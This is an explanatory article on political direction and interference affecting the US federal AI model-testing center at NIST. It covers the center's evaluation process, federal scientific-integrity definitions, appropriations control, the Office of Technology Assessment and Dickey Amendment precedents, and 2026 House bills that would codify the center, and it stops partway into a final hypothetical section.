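# Political interference with US federal AI safety bodies

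## What the federal AI testing center does, and what counts as interference

The United States government tests advanced AI models through a small center inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency of the Department of Commerce. The center has had three names since 2023 and has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026. Its staff test frontier models, the most capable ones at the time, for abilities that could help someone break into computer networks or make a biological or chemical weapon. If the developer agrees, they test the model before its public release. Elected officials and their appointees fund the center, set its aims and choose its director, as they do for most federal science agencies. Political interference goes beyond this ordinary control, but people disagree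 about where it begins.

By November 2026 the center had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press (AP) story, also reported that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, citing two former government officials who spoke anonymously to avoid repercussions for current staff. Two directors had left since April, and the head of NIST was also serving as acting director. In August, members of Congress had begun asking why the center had stopped publishing test reports. The White House did not respond to AP's specific questions about the center.

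### Three names since 2023

The center began as a project of the Biden administration, and its later changes have also come from the executive branch:

- In 2023 the administration set up the AI Safety Institute (AISI) within NIST. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* traces it to an executive order of that year.
- In 2024 the institute got its first leadership team and made its first testing agreements, with the developers Anthropic and OpenAI.
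- In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restructured it, with a new mission, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
- In May 2026 CAISI signed further testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
- On September 29, 2026 President Trump signed an executive order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence", which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented as the start of an era of "Super Intelligence". The third name, CAISSI, follows that vocabulary. It was in use by October 12, when it appeared in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

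The center's testing changed less than its name. It kept evaluating models, published an assessment of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and asked for public comment on how to deploy AI agents securely. Early in Trump's second term, Axios had expected the center to turn from AI safety to AI acceleration.

### The center's tasks

Most of the center's current tasks come from a U.S. Department of Commerce press release, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, which announced the center's second name. The release made the center the industry's main point of contact in the government for testing commercial AI. The center is to reach voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may endanger national security. It writes guidelines with other parts of NIST for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and it helps companies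 develop voluntary standards. It also compares American systems with those of foreign adversaries and checks the foreign systems for backdoors (hidden ways into a system) and other covert behavior. It works on test methods with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the intelligence agencies, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP).

One of the center's listed tasks, which has little to do with measurement, is to represent the United States abroad and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The center therefore has to look for dangers in American models and also argue against foreign rules for them. These two jobs can coexist, but they would conflict if a test result alarmed a foreign regulator.

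The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave the center more work. According to *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's background paper for a hearing, the plan puts the center in the lead on evaluating frontier models for national security risks, including chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It also recommends that the center work on AI incident response, critical infrastructure protection, and technical standards for high-security data centers. The center has $10 million a year for all its work, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News.

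### An evaluation, step by step

A pre-deployment evaluation, which tests a model before its public release, starts with an agreement between the center and the developer. The May 2026 agreements cover evaluation before release, further assessment afterward, and joint research. The developer can refuse to sign, so it has the first chance to limit what the government learns. The Secretary of Commerce and the president also influence the terms. Axios reported that by the time the center announced the new agreements, it had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan. Congress could also intervene by passing a law that makes testing compulsory.

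Next, the developer gives the testers access to the model, and the kind of access determines how much they can learn. If they test only the version customers will use, with its filters and trained refusals in place, a failure to give useful help with a weapon may only mean that those safeguards worked. To learn what the model is able to do, testers also need a version without the safeguards and enough time with it before launch. The center cannot compel a company to provide either. Officials above the center can strengthen the center's bargaining position by backing a request for better access, or weaken it by failing to challenge a poor offer.

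The tests come third. For cyber risks, evaluators can have a model try to find and exploit software flaws on a closed network. For biological and chemical risks, they can give it questions and planning problems relevant to weapons and have specialists grade the answers, without anyone making anything dangerous. The Secretary has chosen the broad fields, telling the center to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as these. The director and technical staff decide which tasks to use, how to score them and how much effort to put into getting the model to succeed. That effort affects the results because a model that fails a task in ten attempts may succeed in a thousand. Cutting staff or computing time can therefore make a model look safer than it is, even if nobody alters the scores.

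The evaluators then report to the developer, which can still fix a weakness or postpone the launch, and to the government agencies that deal with the risk. Managers at NIST and appointees at Commerce may review a draft before it leaves the center, and if the center reported to the White House, officials there could review it too. Some changes at this stage are plainly proper, such as correcting an error or removing a detail that would help an attacker. But an official could also use the review to soften a conclusion, delay the report until after a launch, or reduce the number of agencies that receive it.

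The last step is the public summary, if there is one. Lutnick's list of tasks doesn't require the center to publish, so whoever controls clearance can stop a summary by doing nothing, as the halt in 2026 illustrates. Without a summary, outside researchers can no longer check which version of a model the center tested, or how thoroughly. The AP story compares the center to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes cars into walls, analyzes the data, shares it with the public and then sets national safety standards. The AI center tests models and analyzes the results, but has no authority over the remaining steps.

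### Legal position

The center is part of NIST, which belongs to the Commerce Department, and the Commerce Secretary answers to the president. NIST, the Secretary and the president can each give the center instructions. AP describes the center as "an independent division of the Commerce Department", but no statute makes it independent.

The center also has no founding law of its own. In 2024 the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee passed the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, which the committee says "would authorize a similar center to evaluate AI systems". Committee approval is an early stage in making a law, and in January 2026 the committee was still describing what the bill "would" do, which suggests it had not been enacted. Some of NIST's other AI work does have a basis in law. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 directed NIST to write a voluntary risk management framework,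 and only Congress can repeal that instruction. The center's instructions come from the executive branch. Lutnick rewrote them by announcement in 2025, and a later Secretary could do the same.

The center is not a regulator and cannot order a company to submit a model, forbid a release or impose a fine. It issues no licenses for companies to lobby for, which removes one familiar target of political pressure. Without regulatory powers, its influence depends almost entirely on whether developers, agencies and the public believe its measurements.

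A unit deep inside a department can be independent in how it reaches its results. Chris Fall, then the center's director, used the word in this sense in May 2026 when he spoke of "independent, rigorous measurement science"; he was describing how the staff work, not whom they work for. A laboratory can take its assignments from a politician and still be free to report whatever it finds. The federal rules on scientific integrity try to protect that freedom.

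### Official definitions of political interference

*Protecting the Integrity of Government Science*, published in January 2022, gives the fullest federal definition of political interference in science. A task force of nearly 60 federal scientists wrote the report for the National Science and Technology Council, the White House body that coordinates science policy across agencies, in response to a memorandum President Biden had issued a year earlier. It defines interference as "inappropriate, scientifically unjustified intervention in the conduct, management, communication, or use of science". Interference is political under this definition when political officials carry it out or when political considerations motivate it.

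Either of those conditions is enough. The definition covers a career manager who suppresses a result to please the Secretary and an appointee who distorts one for private reasons. It excludes any intervention with a sound scientific reason, whoever makes it. For example, an appointee who sends back a report because the statistics are wrong is doing ordinary review.

The task force also drew up a table of violations, and several of them match points in an AI evaluation. They include:

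- choosing scientific staff on non-scientific grounds in order to affect a policy outcome
- reassigning experts to other duties in a way that undermines their expertise
- setting review deadlines so tight that the review is flawed or incomplete
- delaying the release of a scientific product without a scientific reason
- exaggerating the uncertainty of a result

A year later, the National Science and Technology Council's *A Framework for Federal Scientific Integrity Policy and Practice* (2023) kept the definition and added a model policy for agencies to adopt or adapt. The model policy applies to political appointees as well as career staff. It also comes closest to an official distinction between interference and ordinary government. Under it, agencies should prohibit inappropriate restrictions on resources that reduce the supply of science "outside of normal budgetary or priority-setting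 processes or without scientific justification". This wording protects a routine budget decision made through normal processes, but "or without scientific justification", read literally, could prohibit the same decision if nobody gave a scientific reason for it. The framework does not resolve this, and its definitions are only examples that each agency may change.

Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), took a different approach. Its *Scientific Integrity* (2022), an audit of four federal health agencies, defined political interference as influences that "seek to undermine impartiality, nonpartisanship, and professional judgment". GAO adapted the wording from guidance for federal statistical agencies, whose figures are useful only if all parties trust them. Under this definition, whether an influence counts as interference depends on its aim, which is hard to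 prove.

The health agencies have since written their own definitions, which GAO tracks. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) forbids inappropriately shaping science "for political advantage or such that it undermines impartiality". Because of the word "or", either a bad motive or a bad effect is enough to break the rule. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), part of HHS, forbids shaping science for inappropriate partisan advantage "such that it undermines" impartiality, which on its face requires both. An official who delayed an awkward report until after an election, without changing it, would probably break the HHS rule but could argue under the NIH rule that the science was left intact.

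These definitions all need one adjustment for an AI testing center. The council's definition accepts only scientific reasons for intervening, but there are also good legal and security reasons to withhold part of a test result, such as a working method of attack. The framework partly allows for this elsewhere by making the free flow of information subject to privacy and classification standards. Political interference can therefore be defined as shaping what a science agency studies, finds or says for political advantage and not on scientific, legal or security grounds. Political direction means elected officials and their appointees lawfully setting an agency's priorities.

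Interference is hard to detect even when it has been defined. The four health agencies told GAO that they had received no formal internal allegations of it between 2010 and 2021. But GAO also interviewed 16 employees at three of the agencies and opened a confidential hotline to staff, and it heard of incidents that people regarded as political interference and had never reported. Some feared retaliation, some did not know how to report, and some assumed that their leaders already knew. The sample is small and GAO was recording perceptions, so these accounts cannot show how common interference was, but they do show that a lack of formal complaints is weak evidence that none occurred.

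One weakness of public accusations is that they tend to follow party lines. GAO cites one from each of two administrations. In 2020 a senior health official alleged retaliation for disclosing, among other things, political pressure to make hydroxychloroquine available as a COVID-19 treatment. In 2021 several members of Congress accused the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) of revising its mask guidance for political purposes. Denials are just as predictable. KTVZ, a local news outlet, noted in its report on the audit that Stephen Hahn and Robert Redfield, who led the Food and Drug Administration and the CDC under Trump, had denied any political interference.

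### Direction, interference and a disputed case

Lutnick's instruction to concentrate on cyber, biological and chemical risks is a clear case of political direction. As Secretary, he has authority over the center, and he openly told staff which risks to study without dictating their findings. Critics who think the list is too short can take that up with him or with Congress. The instruction would start to look like interference if there were evidence that someone had left a risk off the list because a favored company's model was likely to do badly on it.

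An appointee would clearly be interfering if the staff found that a new model could break into well-defended networks, and the appointee had them rewrite the finding as "moderate concern" because the developer was a political ally about to launch its product. The change would fail every definition above because it would have no scientific, legal or security reason. Critics quoted by AP fear something similar, that findings could be "altered or muted in deference to the tech industry". The AP story does not report that this has happened.

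The plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House is harder to classify. Reuters, citing the news site The Information, said in October 2026 that the three would report to Michael Kratsios, the head of OSTP, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official blamed the move on coordination problems with the Commerce Department. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had himself invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the center. Some people told AP that closer ties to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. On that account, the move is political direction because it changes who supervises the work.

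Critics worry that the same change puts political staff closer to the results. The 2023 framework counts removing or reassigning scientific personnel as inappropriate influence when the purpose is to undermine the science, and neither Reuters nor AP offers evidence of such a purpose. Much depends on whether the White House offices would only receive the center's findings or could also change or withhold them, which neither story establishes.

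## Control through the budget

Congress funds the center one year at a time. The executive branch decides how much to request and, after Congress acts, has some influence over when the money arrives. Either branch can therefore change how many models the center tests without instructing its staff about the tests.

### From request to spending

The federal fiscal year starts on October 1, and NIST begins planning for it more than a year ahead. *NIST Budget Update* (Szakal, 2025) describes the process. NIST drafts a request and adjusts it to the Commerce Department's priorities. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, then adjusts it to the president's priorities. The president sends the result to Congress as a proposal, which has no legal force.

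An appropriations subcommittee in each chamber writes a bill covering Commerce, Justice, science and related agencies. The House and Senate must agree on one text, which the president signs. The law gives NIST a lump sum for each of a few large accounts. The center draws on the research account, which received $1.249 billion for fiscal 2026. Congress states most of its wishes for particular programs in the committee reports and explanatory statements that accompany the bill. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Supreme Court held that such statements do not legally bind an agency spending a lump sum. Agencies usually follow them anyway, because the same committees will write next year's bill.

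The wording of these statements affects the center's funding. Federal Budget IQ, a budget-tracking service, quotes the fiscal 2026 statement as setting aside "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and "up to" $10 million of spending through the center. Because the $10 million is a maximum, NIST could give the center less and still follow the statement. The House Appropriations Committee (2026) made the same distinction in its fiscal 2027 report, which set quantum research at "not less than" its 2026 level and the center at "up to" $15 million.

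After the president signs the appropriations law, NIST writes a spend plan. Commerce and OMB review it, and Congress approves it before the funds reach NIST. This gives the executive branch a second chance to shape or slow the spending. Gates and Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* of March 2026 listed that year's spend plan as under executive branch review. Their June update still listed it that way, with three and a half months of the fiscal year left. Neither presentation shows whether the review delayed any of the center's money.

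A delay holds up the center's work before it reduces the center's funding, because NIST can carry unspent research funds into the next year. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* shows that the agency committed only $38.2 million of the $51 million it had for AI in 2025. It planned to commit $70 million in 2026, well above that year's appropriation. These figures cover all of NIST's AI work, and the submission does not explain the slow spending.

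The president can also try to cancel money that Congress has provided. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 lets the president propose a cancellation and withhold the funds for up to 45 days of congressional session while Congress considers it. If Congress does not agree, the executive must release them. A proposal sent late in the fiscal year, known as a pocket rescission, can avoid this requirement because the funds may expire before the 45 days are up. The Trump administration used one on about $4.9 billion of foreign aid in August 2025, and the Supreme Court let it keep most of that money frozen while a lawsuit continued. The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* warns that the administration will keep delaying and redirecting research money unless Congress writes stronger limits into the spending laws.

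### The center's funding since 2024

The first appropriation had support from both parties. The Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding* described the "up to $10 million" for fiscal 2024 as a down payment on the new institute. Ripon Advance, an outlet that covers Republican lawmakers, reported that Senators Todd Young and Mike Rounds also welcomed it.

For fiscal 2025, Congress passed a full-year continuing resolution, a law that mostly carries forward the previous year's funding. According to Szakal, NIST planned to spend $10 million of its basic research funds on AI that year. The plan covered research, test methods and standards but did not name the center, so the center's share is less certain for 2025 than for 2024 or 2026.

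The administration then proposed cutting NIST's laboratory research from $857.2 million to $707.2 million for fiscal 2026, but Congress provided $843.9 million. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Bill Summary* described the wider spending law as rejecting the president's cuts to science. The center again got up to $10 million, the figure ABC News reported in November. NIST puts the center's existing budget at $11 million.

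For fiscal 2027 the administration proposed raising the center's budget from $11 million to $27 million while cutting NIST as a whole by more than half. Much of the NIST cut would come from ending one-time projects that members of Congress had earmarked for outside institutions, but quantum research would also lose 32 percent and biotechnology 35 percent. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* puts the proposed cut to the science agencies in the same bill, such as NASA, at 31.3 percent.

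| Fiscal year | NIST without earmarked outside projects | The center |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, enacted | $1,157.0 million | Up to $10 million |
| 2025, enacted | $1,157.0 million | No separate sum; $10 million planned for NIST AI work generally |
| 2026, enacted | $1,183.9 million | Up to $10 million; NIST counts $11 million |
| 2027, president's request | $854.0 million | $27 million; $28 million in NIST's June presentation |
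| 2027, House committee | $1,025.2 million | Up to $15 million, including a grant program |

NIST said it would spend about $11 million of the extra $16 million on rapid tests of American and foreign systems, and $5 million on research and published evaluations. The center would gain 34 positions, including five for AI evaluation scientists and two for senior specialists in offensive cyber operations. Pay and benefits would cost about $5.1 million in the first year, and much of the rest would go to contracts, services and equipment. With the increase, NIST expected to publish eight rapid test reports on frontier models in 2027 and twelve in 2029, compared with four and five without it.

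House appropriators offered less than the table suggests, because they told NIST to use part of the $15 million for grants on AI chip security and ways to verify where the chips are. Depending on the size of those grants, the center might have little more for testing than before. The committee approved the bill 32 to 28 (House Appropriations Committee, *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026) and sent it to the full House on May 15 as *H.R. 8845*.

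In April, Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 other organizations wrote to House appropriators asking for more funding for NIST and the center (ARI, 2026). The signatories included a software industry association, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Workday. OpenAI also called for more funding. In June, the House Science committee advanced a bill to authorize funding for the center (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026), but appropriators would still have to supply the money.

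The Senate Appropriations Committee did not release its text until November 12, six weeks into the fiscal year. Its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026) supports AI research at NIST in general terms. The government was then running on a continuing resolution due to expire on December 11. On December 8, House appropriators released another stopgap that would provide full-year money for Congress, military construction and veterans, but not for Commerce (House Appropriations Committee, *Committee Releases Bipartisan Measure to Keep Government Open*, 2026). Agencies on a stopgap generally continue at the previous year's rate and cannot start new activities, so the center's 34 new positions would have to wait.

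### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress has closed an expert body before, by ending funding for the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). It created the office in 1972 to give members their own advice on science and technology. The founding law gave it a board of six senators and six representatives, with equal numbers from each party. By 1995 the office had 143 full-time staff and a budget of $21.9 million a year. It produced about 750 studies in all. One of them, from 1983, found little scientific support for using lie detectors to screen employees, and in 1988 Congress barred most private employers from doing so.

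Republicans won both chambers in the 1994 elections after promising to cut spending, and their leaders wanted to start with Congress's own budget. They argued that OTA's studies often arrived too late for the debates they were meant to inform. They also said members could get similar advice from GAO, the Congressional Research Service, the National Academies or universities.

Some Republicans also thought the office was biased against them. In the 1980s it had questioned the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. In a 1984 paper for OTA, the physicist Ashton Carter concluded that a near-perfect shield was too remote a prospect to guide national policy. Defense Department officials demanded that OTA withdraw the paper, but OTA asked outside experts to review it and then stood by it.

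The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had defenders in both parties. Amo Houghton, a New York Republican who had run the glassmaker Corning, led the effort to save it in the House. Houghton's side argued that OTA's board, split evenly between the parties, kept its studies balanced, and that no other congressional agency did technical work of the same depth. They also pointed out that closing it would save very little money. The House voted in June 1995 to keep the office open with a smaller budget, but the Senate did not agree, and the final bill funded only its closure. OTA closed on September 29, 1995.

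It is hard to say how much the old quarrel over missile defense contributed to OTA's closure. The closure came about a decade after Carter's paper, and the same Congress also cut its committee staffs by about a third and shrank GAO, which fits the budget explanation. But OTA was the only one of the three to close. Its bipartisan board made it harder to accuse of bias, but neither party had a strong reason of its own to defend it.

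Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created the Office of Technology Assessment, so the office has existed in law for three decades without any staff. To reopen it, Congress would only need to appropriate money and appoint a board. House appropriators proposed $6 million for this in 2019, without success, and the Government Accountability Office has since expanded its own technology assessment work.

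### The Dickey Amendment

A year after OTA closed, Congress used a rider, a condition on spending, against research on gun violence. In 1993 Arthur Kellermann and colleagues, funded by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), had reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that keeping a gun at home was associated with nearly three times the risk of homicide there. The National Rifle Association (NRA) campaigned to abolish the CDC's injury center, which funded this kind of research. CDC money had also helped pay for a newsletter that urged readers to campaign for gun control, and the agency's critics objected to this as advocacy.

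Congress kept the injury center, but Jay Dickey, a Republican representative from Arkansas, won a rider in the 1996 law that funded the CDC for the following fiscal year. The rider provided that "none of the funds made available for injury prevention and control" at the CDC "may be used to advocate or promote gun control". Congress also took $2.6 million from the center's other work and set it aside for research on traumatic brain injury. The center had spent the same amount on firearm research the year before.

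The rider's literal wording banned advocacy but allowed research. But it did not define "advocate or promote", and a study showing that guns at home were dangerous could easily look like an argument for gun control. Kellermann and Frederick Rivara wrote in *Silencing the Science on Gun Research* (2013) that no federal employee was willing to risk a career or the agency's funding to find out what was allowed.

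A manager's caution made sense even if the chance of punishment was small. Suppose a study costs $500,000, and there is a 5 percent chance that Congress will treat its findings as advocacy and take $20 million from the program. The expected loss is $1 million, twice the cost of the study. Canceling the study carries little risk for the manager, since nobody can point to the findings it would have produced. The risk of running a study also depended on its findings, since Congress was unlikely to cut a program's funding over a study that found no benefit from gun control.

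The CDC became cautious in other ways. In 2011 the *New York Times* reported that the agency asked researchers it funded to warn it before they published work on firearms, and that it passed these warnings to the NRA as a courtesy. Congress extended the restriction to the rest of the Department of Health and Human Services, including the National Institutes of Health (NIH), in the spending law for fiscal 2012. The CDC still counted gun deaths, and in 2002 it began building a national system for recording the circumstances of violent deaths.

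The best-known measure of the decline comes from *Access Denied* (2013), a report by the gun control advocacy group Mayors Against Illegal Guns. It found that CDC funding for firearm injury research fell by 96 percent between 1996 and 2012. In *Funding and Publication of Research on Gun Violence and Other Leading Causes of Death* (2017), David Stark and Nigam Shah used death rates to predict research funding for 30 leading causes of death. From 2004 to 2015, gun violence research received about $22 million, or 1.6 percent of the predicted $1.4 billion, and produced 4.5 percent of the predicted number of publications.

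The rider cannot account for all of that gap, because at the old rate of $2.6 million a year the CDC would have spent only about $31 million over the same twelve years. Firearm research was already a small field in 1996, and the rider's larger effect may have been to stop it from growing. The 96 percent fall is better evidence of what happened at the CDC, but the rider and the loss of the $2.6 million came together, so their effects are hard to separate.

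In 2013 President Obama directed the CDC to study gun violence, but Congress did not provide the $10 million he requested, and little changed. In 2018 Congress kept the rider, but the statement accompanying that year's spending law noted the health secretary's position that the CDC had authority to study the causes of gun violence. This clarification reduced the legal doubt, but researchers also needed money, and it came with no new funding. For fiscal 2020 Congress provided $25 million, split equally between the CDC and NIH, and federal funding of the field resumed on a larger scale.

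### What a rider or a zero would do to the AI center

A similar rider might forbid the center to use its funds "to promote the regulation of artificial intelligence". The House report's directions for the center include no such rider. Under one, the center could still test models, but a finding that an American model could help someone make a biological weapon would give supporters of regulation a strong argument. Managers might therefore test fewer American models or keep the results private. They could keep publishing tests of Chinese models with little risk, so the center would still appear active.

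The effect could be worse than at the CDC, which could stop studying guns and continue its work on falls, burns and car crashes. Judging whether AI models are dangerous is the center's main job, so it has no comparable work to fall back on. But companies and the center's British counterpart also test AI models and would continue if the center stopped, whereas many gun researchers worked at universities and relied on federal grants.

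The 2027 budget request already contains vague language, describing the $5 million for research and published evaluations as promoting AI that protects "free speech and American values". This stated purpose carries no penalty, so it is much weaker than the Dickey Amendment. Still, evaluators would have to decide what counts as an American value in a test result, and they might look to their superiors for the answer.

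NIST also said it would follow new government-wide guidance on grants that restricts the use of federal money to publish research. Unless a statute specifically requires publication, a federal agency must approve the expense in advance. The stated aim is to stop taxpayers paying several times for the same research, and the rule mainly concerns payments to journals. It would probably have little effect on reports the center posts on a government website. If officials applied it more broadly, the center's evaluations could require advance approval, because no statute requires the center to publish them.

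Congress was able to close OTA by removing its line from the spending bill. The center has no line of its own, only a sentence in the documents that accompany the bill. If Congress deleted that sentence, NIST could still pay for the center out of its general research money. To be sure of closing the center, Congress would have to forbid NIST to spend anything on it.

The executive could do the same thing more quietly. Since the center's $10 million is a maximum, the Commerce Department could approve a spend plan that gave it much less. Congress might object, but it would have trouble enforcing language that set no minimum. OTA worked for Congress and was largely out of the president's reach, so its history offers little evidence about this danger.

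### Small budgets and hostile ones

The center has had little money since it began, so its small budget is by itself weak evidence of political hostility. The spending laws for 2024 and 2026 both capped its funding at $10 million. President Biden, whose administration created the center, signed the first, and President Trump, whose administration changed its mission, signed the second. In 2026 the Trump administration proposed more than doubling the center's budget while cutting most of the laboratory programs around it, which would be an unlikely request if it were trying to deprive the center of money. The House committee's smaller increase looks more like ordinary competition for money, since the same bill gave NIST's laboratories less than they had received the year before.

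In the CDC case, by contrast, Congress cut the exact amount that one line of research had cost, soon after that research had angered a powerful lobby, and attached a warning to the rest of the money. A similar cut at the center would be suspicious if it followed an embarrassing test of a favored company's model, or if it reduced funding for tests of American models but not foreign ones.

A budget shortfall can damage the center's work even if no one intends it to. NIST estimates that without its budget increase, the center would publish half as many rapid test reports in 2027. With less money for computing and staff, it would also have to choose between testing more models and testing each one thoroughly. The center's small budget also makes it easier to influence. An extra $5 million would be negligible for most federal departments, but it is half of the center's yearly allocation, so officials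 can exert influence by offering or withholding that much, without threatening a cut.

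## Control through legislation and oversight

Spending laws determine how much the center can do each year, but not whether it exists or what it is for. Congress could settle both by codifying the center, or establishing it in statute. Members of both parties have tried to do this since 2024, and in the summer of 2026 one House Republican proposed three different texts on federal oversight of AI. Congress can also influence the center without passing legislation, because its committees can write letters, call witnesses and demand documents.

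### What a founding law would change

A law establishing the center would remove most of the Commerce Secretary's power to remake it by announcement. The center's name, place in the government and main tasks would stay the same until Congress amended the law, and a president would need majorities in both chambers to abolish the center.

Such a law would bind the executive more tightly if it said the center "shall" do something by a certain date, because a court could then order the center to comply. The word "may" would leave the choice to the official in charge. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court held that judges can compel an agency to act only where the law requires a specific action. A general duty to measure AI risks would therefore be hard to enforce in court, since the center could meet it with one test a year or fifty.

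The executive would still have much control over the center. Unless the law provided otherwise, the Secretary would choose the director, rank the statutory tasks and decide how many people to hire. The center would also depend on yearly appropriations. The Office of Technology Assessment closed after Congress stopped funding it, even though the law that created it was never repealed.

### Three texts from 2026

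Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored all three. The broadest, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), is a discussion draft that he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote and released in early June. It covers the workforce, cybersecurity and research as well as AI safety, and it would bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. One section would establish the center and give it 27 duties, from testing foreign models to keeping a list of high-priority occupations for job training. The center would also license private auditors, called independent verification organizations, to check how well developers of frontier models control catastrophic risks.

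The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) deals only with the center. Obernolte introduced it on June 18 as H.R. 9363. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) bill tracker page, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), lists five Republican and two Democratic cosponsors. The bill is based on one that the House Science Committee passed in 2024, and its main section still has that bill's title as its heading. On June 25 the committee adopted a substitute text, which the House Science Committee's *Full Committee Markup* describes as making conforming and technical changes. The substitute (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) keeps the same chain of command, from the Secretary through the head of NIST.

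The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), now H.R. 9925, followed in July. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) described it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the Great American AI Act. It keeps many of the earlier draft's rules for developers and auditors but does not mention the center. It transfers most of the director's regulatory work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. A single line in the bill's definitions creates this post and has the Commerce Secretary appoint the under secretary.

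| | Great American AI Act (draft) | AI Security and Innovation Act (as drafted) | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, under the Commerce Secretary | Center for AI Security and Innovation, in NIST | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Who appoints the head | Commerce Secretary | Commerce Secretary, acting through the head of NIST | Commerce Secretary |
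| Senate confirmation | None | None | None |
| Fixed term | None | None | None |
| Funding authorized | $100 million a year for fiscal 2027–2029, plus fees | $20 million a year for fiscal 2027–2032 | None, apart from fees to cover the cost of registering developers |
| Special hiring powers | Any number of technical experts, paid up to the vice president's salary | Up to 15 such experts | None |
| Publication | Periodic summaries of audit findings; no rule for the center's own model tests | Standards and guidelines required; model tests optional | Yearly incident report to Congress and the president; companies must publish their own reports |
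| Direct access to the White House | National Security Council and OSTP | National Security Council and OSTP | Yearly incident report only |
| Expiry | After three years | After five years | None |

None of the texts would do much to protect the head of the office. The Senate would not vote on the appointment, and the head would have no fixed term or for-cause protection, so the Secretary could in principle dismiss them at any time. Only the AI Security and Innovation Act sets a qualification, and it is loose. The director must have relevant experience and be qualified to give advice and leadership.

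The FRONTIER Act is unusual in letting the Secretary of Commerce appoint a new Under Secretary without Senate confirmation. The president nominates the department's other under secretaries, including the one who runs NIST, and the Senate confirms them. The new Under Secretary would write binding rules, license auditors and receive companies' unredacted safety reports. The lack of a confirmation requirement may be unintentional. The June draft gave these powers to a center director appointed by the Secretary, and the drafters may have changed the title without changing the method of appointment. The bill also refers several times to lettered subsections of its definitions that do not exist, which suggests hasty drafting.

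The Under Secretary would only advise on the gravest decisions. The Secretary could suspend the development or use of a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and would have to consult the Under Secretary first but would not need their agreement. The Secretary would have to notify Congress within three days, publish any final order with written reasons, and defend it in court if the company sued. No one else in the executive branch, including the president, could restrict a model on that ground by any other route. These rules limit arbitrary action, but the Secretary could weaken one of them. If the Secretary has published test methods that bear on the case, a technical assessment using those methods must come before the formal finding, so a Secretary who wanted to avoid this step would have a reason not to publish any.

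### Money, staff and expiry dates

House appropriators had already offered the center less than $20 million for 2027, so the gap between $20 million and $100 million matters less than it seems. The fees in the Great American AI Act could matter more. The director could charge licensed auditors and large developers for the center's costs and spend the proceeds without waiting for an appropriation. A hostile appropriations subcommittee could not remove that income by deleting a sentence, but the center would depend partly on the companies it tests. The draft limits that risk by capping the fees at the center's costs and requiring the director to set them through public rulemaking.

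The special hiring powers could also both help the center and expose it to political control. They would let it pay engineers far more than normal government rates, which it needs to do to compete with AI companies. The AI Security and Innovation Act would allow only 15 of these appointments, although the Secretary could hire other staff under ordinary rules. In both texts, the Secretary, not the director, appoints the experts, and the usual federal hiring laws do not apply to them. A Secretary could therefore choose technical staff for their loyalty, and neither text prohibits this.

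Expiry dates would give Congress its own means of influencing the center. If either text became law in December 2026, the center would lose its statutory basis in December 2029 under the Great American AI Act and in December 2031 under the AI Security and Innovation Act. As the date approached, the center would need votes for renewal, which would give it a reason to avoid results that angered members of Congress. A time limit is still defensible, because a list of tasks written in 2026 may not suit the AI systems of 2031.

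Both texts would also give the director a place in any White House process on AI policy and permission to send assessments directly to the National Security Council and OSTP. This could make it harder for a Secretary to keep an unwelcome result from the president's security staff. It would also bring White House officials closer to the center's work, and seeing results before anyone else might become normal for them. The provision does not name the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), whose head was one of the two officials due to supervise the center's senior staff under the plan reported in October.

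### An order to stop publishing

Suppose each of these texts had been in force in June 2026 and the Secretary had then ordered the office to stop releasing test reports.

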